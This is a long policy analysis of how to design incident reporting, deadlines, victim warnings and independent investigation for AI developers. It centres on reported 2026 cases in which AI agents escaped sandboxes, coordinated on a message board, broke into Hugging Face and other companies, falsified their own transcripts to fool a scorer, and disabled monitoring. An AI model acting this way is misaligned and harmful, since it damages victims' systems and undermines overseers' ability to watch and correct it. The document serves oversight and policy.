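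**Grouping.** If several events have the same cause, the developer should assess them together and apply the tier that the group as a whole reaches. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes, and give each a different time window. A rule like this would have required OpenAI to compare the May escapes with the June takeover, which might have exposed the connection its managers missed.

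Sidhu and colleagues list how to tell when one incident ends and another begins as an open problem. A regulator has to choose one rule for counting incidents at every company. Counting by cause is the most sensible choice, because the developer fixes causes, and a single flaw can let any number of agents escape.

A count is most useful for spotting change. For ongoing harms with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal rise in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. The same idea works for small escapes. If a developer that usually counts 15 a quarter counts 60, the regulator should ask what happened. It would need a year or two of figures to know what is usual. The regulator should not rank companies by their totals, which depend partly on how hard people look. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated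 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that looks harder will find more incidents and would rank worse as a result.

### How many reports would arrive

A rough calculation shows how much work the three tiers would create. Every input is an assumption, and only the number of events per developer has any connection to a real figure:

- **Developers:** ten have to report.
- **Events:** each has 80 reportable events a year. This borrows California's untested count for OpenAI, which may cover more or less than a year.
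- **Tiers:** 2% of events need an immediate report, 18% need a short report, and 80% go into the periodic count.
- **Agency time:** staff spend 120 hours on an immediate report, 6 hours on a short report and 4 hours on each developer's quarterly count.
- **Working year:** one employee works 1,600 hours.

Ten developers with 80 events each produce 800 events a year. Of these, 16 need an immediate report (16 × 120 = 1,920 hours) and 144 need a short report (144 × 6 = 864 hours). The other 640 appear in 40 quarterly counts (40 × 4 = 160 hours). The total is 2,944 hours, slightly less than the work of two full-time employees. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

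| Case | Immediate | Short | Counted only | Agency hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 16 | 144 | 640 | 2,944 | 1.8 |
| Half of the counted events need short reports | 16 | 464 | 320 | 4,864 | 3.0 |
| 10% of events need immediate reports, drawn from the short ones | 80 | 80 | 640 | 10,240 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as many events | 160 | 1,440 | 6,400 | 28,000 | 17.5 |
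| No tiers; full treatment for every event | 800 | 0 | 0 | 96,000 | 60.0 |

The threshold for an immediate report has the largest effect on the workload. Moving 320 events from the count to short reports adds about one employee, while moving just 64 from short to immediate reports adds between four and five. A legislature worried about volume should therefore keep the top tier narrow, but it can include more events in the lower tiers. Treating every escape like the Hugging Face break-in would require 60 staff on these assumptions. The emergency office's objection is strong against a law that does this, but weak against one that requires only a few lines about most escapes.

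The workload for companies looks manageable too. Each developer would file one or two immediate reports and about 14 short ones a year. If each short report takes two working days, the 14 would take about 28. That is little work for a large frontier developer, though it would be a greater burden on a smaller one.

The number of events is the least certain input and could easily be too low. Developers are running more agents for longer, and better monitoring will uncover escapes they now miss. Ten times as many events would require about 18 staff, a significant but not impossible budget request for a state emergency office. Grouping events by cause would reduce the number.

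The starting case's 160 immediate and short reports are close to the 165 that nuclear plants filed in 2024, and other reporting systems handle far more. NASA's aviation safety system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them short accounts from pilots and other aviation staff. In its 2024 proposal for critical infrastructure, CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, at a total cost of about $2.6 billion to government and industry. That is about $12,000 a report, but much of the money would go to other work, such as reading the rule and preserving records, some of it at companies that never have an incident to report.

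These systems also have advantages that a new AI office would lack. NASA has experienced aviation staff to help sort its reports, and the nuclear commission has inspectors who can find what a plant leaves out. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. An AI office that received only what developers chose to report would need a way to check a sample of the events developers had placed in the lowest tier, since a company that wanted to avoid attention would put its events there.

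A legislature's first threshold will probably be wrong, because nobody has good figures on how often agents escape. Bommasani and colleagues recommend tying thresholds to a stated policy goal and letting officials change them later, including by replacing the measure itself. Since 1988, the nuclear commission has screened out shutdowns with no loss of safety equipment because it judged that most of them posed little risk.

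An AI regulator could review its tiers each year by checking which short reports turned out to matter and which immediate reports did not. It should have to publish its reasons for any change. Otherwise, an understaffed office might raise the threshold just as incidents become more common, and reports would fall while the danger grew.

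## Deciding who reports, how fast, to whom and with what protection

In the spring of 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run by one outside firm, Irregular. The four developers announced the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last, on September 18 (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Even a well-worded reporting trigger could have failed here, because the developers apparently did not know about the breaches for about two months and Irregular had no duty to report them.

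### Who should report

OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, while the models' instructions described a simulation. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* explains how this misled Google's model, Gemini. In one task, a fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to enter the real company's service. In two other cases, it found credentials in public online repositories and used them.

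SB 53 binds companies that train frontier models, so a firm that only tests them has no duty to report. The specimen trigger has the same gap. Each developer could report at most its own part of the problem and had to decide alone whether that part mattered. Google decided it did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but each time it had already gotten into another company's systems.

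Constantin argues that a single misconfigured test points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four separate escapes would be evidence of what models can do. That is mostly right about the cause, but the models also behaved differently once they were out. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal Anthropic research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its own target. A testing firm that works for several developers is well placed to make such comparisons, and a regulator would want to see them.

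A duty on the testing firm alone would not be enough either. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, had identified all three of its incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted it. The testing firm knows how it set up the environment, but the developer may hold the only full transcripts.

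The developer and the testing firm should therefore both have a duty to report, and should be allowed to file jointly. A testing firm should also have to tell the developer within a day of noticing a breach. The law would need to override any confidentiality clause that forbids these disclosures. Testing firms depend on developers' fees, so one that reported voluntarily could lose work to a competitor that stayed quiet. A duty on all testing firms would remove that advantage. To avoid discouraging independent research, a legislature could limit the duty to firms that test a frontier model under an agreement with its developer.

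Testers can report incidents themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing. The model had internet access by design. But the institute does not depend on developers' fees, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what a private contractor would do.

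Victims are a poor choice for the main reporting duty because they may not know they were breached. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not detected the activity. Victims should still be able to report, and California should require its emergency office to review their reports instead of leaving that review optional.

### When the clock should start

The main deadlines in American laws and bills are 24 hours for imminent danger; 72 hours in New York, Illinois and CISA's proposed rule; seven days in Moran's bill; and 15 days in California.

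The table applies those periods to four dates in OpenAI's timeline, on the assumption that the trigger is broad enough to cover the earlier escapes. SB 53's trigger does not cover them.

| If the period began on | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26, when staff saw forbidden internet access | May 27 | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27, when responders noticed the message board | June 28 | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
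| July 5, when responders discovered the package service takeover | July 6 | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | July 21 | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

The date a reporting deadline is counted from matters much more than the number of days allowed. Agents entered Hugging Face on July 11, so even the shortest deadline, counted from July 20, would produce a report more than a week too late to warn anybody. If the count had started on May 26, even California's 15-day deadline would have produced a report a month before the break-in, although it would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

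California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The parties can easily disagree about when discovery happened. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August timeline, the company's own responders made the connection first.

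A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic needed about a day to find breaches that had been in its transcripts since the spring. Under a 15-day rule, its careful review on July 24 would have created a deadline of August 8, whereas it would have had no deadline if it had never opened the transcripts.

One remedy is a "should have known" standard, which starts the clock when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the event. American health-privacy rules already do this. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day that anyone on the organisation's staff, or an agent acting for it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A version for AI developers could read:

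> The period begins on the first day that the developer's staff, or anyone testing the model for the developer, knew facts suggesting that a reportable event had probably happened, or would have known them with reasonable diligence.

The words about staff matter most for OpenAI, because what its responders knew about the message board would count even if its leaders had never heard of it. The words "reasonable diligence" matter most for Anthropic, because nobody there seems to have looked before July 23.

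Hindsight is the main problem with this standard. A stray web request looks ominous once everyone knows what followed, and a court could be too hard on staff who saw hundreds of similar alerts that week. Companies could also be penalized for keeping good logs, since they would be expected to have read them all. And the standard can't make a company report an incident it doesn't know about; it only allows a penalty afterwards.

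For these reasons the standard works best alongside a duty to monitor training and tests, so that companies know in advance how hard they have to look. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would require such monitoring. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A court could presume that a developer that met the monitoring duty had been diligent, which would deal with much of the hindsight problem.

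Automated alerts are not enough on their own. According to California's account in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected within minutes on September 20 that an agent in training had escaped its sandbox, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

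A useful monitoring duty would therefore require the developer to:

- keep its monitoring and logs out of the agents' reach;
- put somebody on call with the authority to stop a run;
- check the transcripts of any test run without the usual safeguards within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks.

Nobody can read every transcript of tens of thousands of agents, so the check would have to combine automated searches with a sample read by people.

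The different deadlines also suit different tiers. A developer should have 24 hours to report an agent that is still active in someone else's systems, and 72 hours to give a first account of any other top-tier event. Fifteen days is reasonable for a short report. Under any of these deadlines, the rules should allow the first account to contain many unknowns.

### Which office should receive the report

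No existing office is a perfect recipient.

| Recipient | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | Existing contacts with police and other emergency services | Power to demand logs, in California's case |
| US Commerce Department | Staff who test frontier models | Distance from the industry, which it also promotes |
| CISA | Experience in connecting reports of cyberattacks | A rule that asks about an AI agent's behaviour |
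| EU AI Office | Specialist staff and the power to fine | Authority over companies with no EU business |

Among the American options, CISA has the strongest case for receiving reports of escaped agents. Victims of cyberattacks already report to it voluntarily, so it could match a victim's report with a developer's. But it would need help from the Commerce Department's model testers to understand why an agent acted as it did. Congress could require a single federal form that goes to both agencies. Until it does, a state office is the only realistic recipient in the United States, and a company that does business in Europe may have to file there too.

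Filing in several places matters less if the offices share the reports they receive, but California's provisions for sharing are limited. The emergency office and the attorney general may pass reports on but do not have to, and they must first strongly consider risks such as exposing trade secrets. The list of permitted recipients omits the EU AI Office, and its phrase "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies.

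Urgent reports may not reach the emergency office quickly either. A company can send its 24-hour report to an appropriate authority, such as a local police department, and then take the full 15 days to tell the emergency office.

The emergency office can accept an equivalent federal rule, which would spare companies from filing twice. But the federal rule does not have to provide for sending reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them. Before using this power, the office should get a written agreement that it will receive copies.

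Other states had even less information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the break-in. It also says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, although the company was testing it internally. A factual report to officials would make that mistake less likely.

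Under a reasonable sharing rule, the agency that receives a top-tier report would forward it to the other agencies within a day and send less serious reports in batches. Every recipient should have to follow the same confidentiality rules as the first. Otherwise, developers will limit every report to what they would tell the agency most likely to leak it.

### Warning the organisation that an agent broke into

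The developer should have a duty to warn anyone whose systems, accounts or data its agents reached, separate from its duty to report to a regulator, so that victims can take steps such as changing their passwords. This duty should apply to every such event, including those too small for an immediate report to the regulator, because a breach that is minor to the developer may be serious for a small firm.

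Anthropic's experience suggests that a short deadline is realistic. It identified its three incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified the affected organisations on Monday, July 27. A 24-hour deadline would have required it to notify them by Saturday. When Anthropic published its account, it had still not reached one of them. Google has said that it informed all three organisations, but not when.

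The warning should list what the agent opened or changed, which credentials it used, when it was active and what traces the victim should look for. It should also include the developer's name and its commitment to preserve the logs. When an agent uses a stolen password, the developer may need to warn both the password's owner and the owner of the system it opened. If the agent exploited an unknown flaw, the software's maker also needs to hear about it, as JFrog did a day after OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package service.

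The developer will not be able to identify some owners within a day. The rule could require reasonable efforts to do so, and CISA or its foreign equivalents could pass on warnings that the developer cannot deliver. Police may occasionally want a delay to protect an investigation, but the case for delay is much weaker here than with criminal hackers because the developer already knows the source of the intrusion.

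### Confidentiality and people who speak up

SB 53's exemption from the public records law makes sense for a first report, which may describe an unpatched flaw or contain a victim's secrets, but permanent secrecy is harder to defend. The public will get only the state's anonymised yearly report, and because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to tell which company was involved.

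It would be better to publish a summary of each top-tier event once the victim has been warned and the relevant flaws have been fixed, waiting perhaps 90 days at most. The summary should name the developer and explain which controls failed. Less serious events could appear as quarterly totals. Other developers would learn from the summaries, and anyone could compare them with a company's public statements.

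Employees are the main check on a developer that knows about an event and keeps quiet. NPR reports that California alleges OpenAI discouraged its employees from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested the allegation. The attorney general's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Employees who do so could still lose their jobs.

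SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of catastrophic danger or disclose a violation of the act itself. A broader trigger would automatically strengthen that protection, because hiding a reportable escape would become a violation. Employees could point to an event on a list without having to argue that a catastrophe was likely.

But the law covers only employees whose work involves these risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the message board might not qualify, and neither would a contractor at a testing firm. The protection should cover anyone who works on or tests the models and has reasonable grounds to believe a reportable event took place.

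### What California's lawsuit means for disclosure

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law, both older than SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's statutes in those two areas and does not mention SB 53's duty to report.

The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. It also says that letting agents into other organisations' systems was itself an unlawful or unfair practice. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm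 from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, but OpenAI could reply that most of this harm never happened.

The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each customer who relied on a misleading statement.

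Part of the evidence in the complaint against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications, including its voluntary incident disclosures, an October report about agents disabling monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson cites the same openness in the company's defence, saying in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations.

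**Liability and candour.** A company lawyer watching this case might well advise a client to publish less. OpenAI didn't have to publish a minute-by-minute chronology of its mistakes, and the attorney general would have had less to quote from a competitor that had kept quiet. Other plaintiffs can use the same material. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on publicly reported incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If disclosing an incident leads to a lawsuit, engineers may also stop writing down candid explanations of what went wrong.

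The argument for holding companies liable even when they report is that reporting does little if a company can report one escape after another without consequences. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering the takeover of its package service. The prospect of a large judgment might have made it wait. Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. By the time of the lawsuit, the complaint says, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, against the more than 80 it admitted to investigators. California accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the state is largely objecting to what OpenAI held back.

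There is little evidence yet of a chilling effect on disclosure. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in September, and OpenAI went on publishing unflattering findings in October and November. But the lawsuit is only weeks old, and how other developers respond will matter more. Giving companies broad immunity because of a harm that nobody has yet observed would be a mistake. Limiting how courts can use a report is a less drastic precaution.

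### How aviation separates learning from punishment

American aviation has dealt with this conflict for half a century by separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report voluntarily to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

The regulator cannot use these reports for punishment unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who commits a lesser violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days of when they knew, or should have known, of the violation. This applies even if the regulator learns of the event in another way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The regulator can still find that a violation took place, but it waives the penalty.

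AI regulators could copy this division by seriousness. Small escapes resemble the slips that pilots report to NASA, so a developer that reports them promptly could avoid penalties for the escapes themselves. An attack on another company is closer to an accident, and the ordinary law should apply. The comparison is imperfect because NASA receives reports from many thousands of individuals, whose names it can hide, while an AI agency would receive them from a handful of well-known companies. Anonymity would work better for individual employees, who could report to a neutral body as pilots do.

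For the companies' own reports, CIRCIA offers a better model. It keeps a report, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of evidence, but leaves a company's other records open to discovery. A version for AI incidents could say:

> (1) No party may use a timely, good-faith report, or a record created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil action.
>
> (2) Paragraph (1) does not protect logs, transcripts or any other record that exists for another purpose.
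>
> (3) Paragraph (1) does not apply to an action over a late, false or missing report.

With this rule, a developer could describe its failures frankly without giving a plaintiff a written admission to use against it. A plaintiff could still prove the same failures from the logs, which the monitoring duty would ensure existed. The rule would have barely affected California's lawsuit, because public blog posts and answers to a subpoena are not mandatory reports.

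If the law protects confidential reports but not blog posts, a cautious company may be candid in the reports and publish nothing. A legislature that adopts the protection should therefore also adopt the mandatory public summaries.

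## Arranging outside review of a reported incident

A company can write an honest incident report and still get the facts wrong. On July 21, OpenAI gave the public an explanation of its agents' motive that investigators from METR and Redwood Research later corrected. OpenAI was still investigating and may have made an honest mistake, but a mandatory report filed that week would have contained the same error.

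A report is also the company's account of its own failure, and California's emergency office has no express power to demand the underlying logs. An external review by people independent of the company can test that account. The METR and Redwood investigation is the best available example of how much such a review can find and how much a company can exclude from it.

### What the investigators could see

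The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company later invited them back twice, for two days each time.

The extra visits greatly improved the findings. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the team took random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one, but often failed. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

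On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose using a simple search that the team could check. The team already had some of them. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for about six more. It learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If the review had ended on July 31 as planned, the public might still not know about the falsification.

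The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each set of data. It spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not question the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR did not notice Sol lying but could not rule it out.

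### What they found and what they agreed to leave out

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the investigators' report with OpenAI's own. The investigators added the most information about the agents' motive, the scale of their cooperation and their tampering with records.

One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began quickly joined in. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though at most six had briefly considered it.

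At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. In one, the record shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly run a different command. All the falsified entries the team found were small tests like this one.

In every case the team saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. This makes the break-in less likely to qualify under California's deception item, although Sol's charitable reading of other agents is a reason for caution. It also contradicts Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which says the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

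OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so some accounts describe the window as a single week. OpenAI chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator control of its package service that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits were sensible for a study of one attack, but they left out the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19.

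**The questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed anything;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour, a question OpenAI asked to add.

The review's terms specifically excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also did not examine what OpenAI knew and when, because the review was limited to seven questions and that was not one of them. They could not check, for example, OpenAI's statement that the leaders handling the July 5 response had not known about the message board.

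The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or confirm its claims. OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. Their work may have made the report more accurate, but advisers engaged by the company are not external reviewers.

METR disclosed all these limits. OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access during an ongoing investigation and for providing more data when they asked. A less cooperative company could have refused at any point, and no AI law would have prevented that.

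### The powers a reviewer needs

Each limit on the METR investigation suggests a power that a reviewer should have by law.

A public body should appoint the reviewer and pay for the work, perhaps from a levy on all frontier developers. OpenAI chose its investigators, and Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to the company about "hand-picked investigators". METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Concern about future access was probably a greater pressure than money. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and was conscious that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about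 being invited back.

A reviewer should be able to search the logs directly, test whether they are complete, and interview managers as well as researchers. It should also be able to analyse the logs with a model that had no part in the incident, such as an open model running on the reviewer's own machines.

Access to records helps investigators less if they can't interpret them. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) notes that the company described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". He adds that safety researchers have warned that technical changes in Astra could make an investigation like METR's harder to repeat. METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. A legislature could require developers to explain, before they run such a model, what records an investigator would have instead.

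**Preservation of evidence.** By July 19, agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran the message board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so, but it did not have the transcripts that would show whether they had.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI on August 3, two weeks after the company linked its agents to the attack. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of material and warned of court sanctions if it did not. The duty to preserve evidence should begin automatically, as soon as a company learns of a reportable event. It should cover transcripts, prompts, alerts, staff messages and a copy of the model, and the company should store them where agents cannot reach them.

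The reviewer should be free to set the scope of the review and to follow an event's causes as far back as they go. In this case, the causes went back to May.

**A right to publish.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR kept the right to describe these terms and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text.

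Terms like these vary between reviews because the parties negotiate them each time. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR says that the four participating companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control". A law should require the better terms. Under it, the company could object to disclosing a trade secret or an unpatched flaw, but the reviewer would decide.

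Most reviews will not require security clearance. But OpenAI's agents have probed US government websites, and someone investigating a serious breach at an agency may need classified information about its systems. A few cleared staff would be enough, provided the reviewer also publishes an unclassified account.

### Investigators of single events

Aviation has the most developed model for outside review. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation makes prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation and separates the investigation from any process for assigning blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads, and others, such as the countries where the aircraft was designed or registered, may send representatives. The lead country must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and should try to finish the investigation within a year. This structure would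 suit an incident in which a Californian company's AI agents attack a server in Germany.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the outside reviewer for aircraft accidents. It can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The board lets manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts but keeps their lawyers out of the investigation. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have one less reason to resist an investigation.

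In a Guardian article that Common Dreams summarises, Arnold and Llerena propose a similar federal body for AI. Investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would be limited to the incident. One agency would have priority over others, and it could hire outside experts such as METR. They point out that no government agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI.

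The closest thing the United States has had in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts within the Department of Homeland Security. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email, and criticised the company's security culture. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on cooperation. An executive order had created it, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks.

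An AI board would therefore need a statute, though a statute would not fully protect it. President Trump removed the vice chair of the NTSB, a board established by statute, in May 2025.

| Investigator | Who chooses it | Can it compel evidence? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | The company | No | The company, by agreement | The investigators, after the company's redactions |
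| NTSB | The president, with Senate approval | Yes | The board | The board, within legal limits |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 | The Department of Homeland Security | No | The government | The government |
| State attorney general | Voters, in most states | Yes | The attorney general, within state law | The attorney general and the courts |
| Member of Congress writing a letter | Voters | No | The member | The member |

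Attorneys general have real power to investigate, and California's investigation produced the count of more than 80 losses of control. But they look for violations of law, so a case may establish who should pay without explaining why the sandbox failed.

Letters from Congress are much weaker. Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10 asking for logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 without the logs and pointed him to existing publications, including METR's report. His second letter lists questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often models had reached the internet without permission and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. METR's report could not have answered the first question, because the terms of the review excluded it. A company can thus use a narrow outside review to deflect broader questions.

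Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to provide internal communications and technical details. According to CyberScoop, he also complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what came before and after the attack. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* cautions that his 16 questions are not a subpoena. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but it has few staff who could interpret a thousand agent transcripts.

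### Audits, verification and embedded evaluators

Several other schemes concern a company's practices in general. An auditor typically checks whether a company meets a standard, while an investigator works back from an event to its causes, including causes that no standard mentions. An audit of OpenAI in June might have confirmed that it had a sandbox, monitoring tools and an on-call team, but it could easily have missed that the team had seen a message board and not told the leaders who later needed to know.

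An auditor who approved a sandbox should not investigate its failure, because the auditor's own work may have been at fault. Audits still help prevent incidents, and an investigator can learn from earlier audits.

- **Illinois.** SB 315 will require independent audits of developers every year. A yearly audit could come many months after an incident, when logs may be gone and the company may have replaced the model.
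- **California.** Two bills in the 2025–26 session dealt with who may check AI companies. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify developers' safety practices, and an early version offered verified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The second idea would also suit investigators. Neither bill creates an incident investigator, and a drafter should check what became of both after the session ended.
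- **Congress.** Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The date and description match the FRONTIER Act and its verification organisations. Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors, but it would not give them the independence of an investigator if developers chose and paid them.
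- **The White House accord.** Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on September 29. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives an investigator nothing to rely on when a company refuses.

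Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work continuously inside a company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to hosting them and that OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same.

Embedded evaluators have the great advantage of being present before anything goes wrong. An evaluator who saw the June 27 alert could have asked why agents meant to be separate were exchanging notes. But the company controls evaluators' access and can end the arrangement, and after months of working alongside its staff, they may come to share its assumptions. They would be valuable witnesses after an incident, though somebody else should lead the investigation, because the investigators would have to examine what the evaluators had missed.

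*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. More auditors and evaluators would also increase the number of people who could staff an investigation.

### The case against a standing board

A permanent board costs money even in a year with few incidents, though the sums look modest. The earlier estimate of 16 top-tier reports a year rests on assumed inputs, but it gives a rough scale. If four of those reports led to full investigations, and each took five people three months, the board would need five full-time investigators. If each investigation used as much computing as METR's, that would add about $1.6 million. Managers, lawyers and security-cleared offices would raise the total, and a legislature could reduce it by placing the board inside an existing agency.

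Developers will say that a board would expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to break out of a sandbox. The risk is real, since a full account of an escape is partly a set of instructions, but reviewers can read sensitive material without publishing all of it. METR's team read over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and OpenAI protected its secrets by limiting what the team published. Similarly, in aviation, the NTSB listens to cockpit recordings but may not release the audio, and publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. An AI board could treat agents' raw reasoning in the same way.

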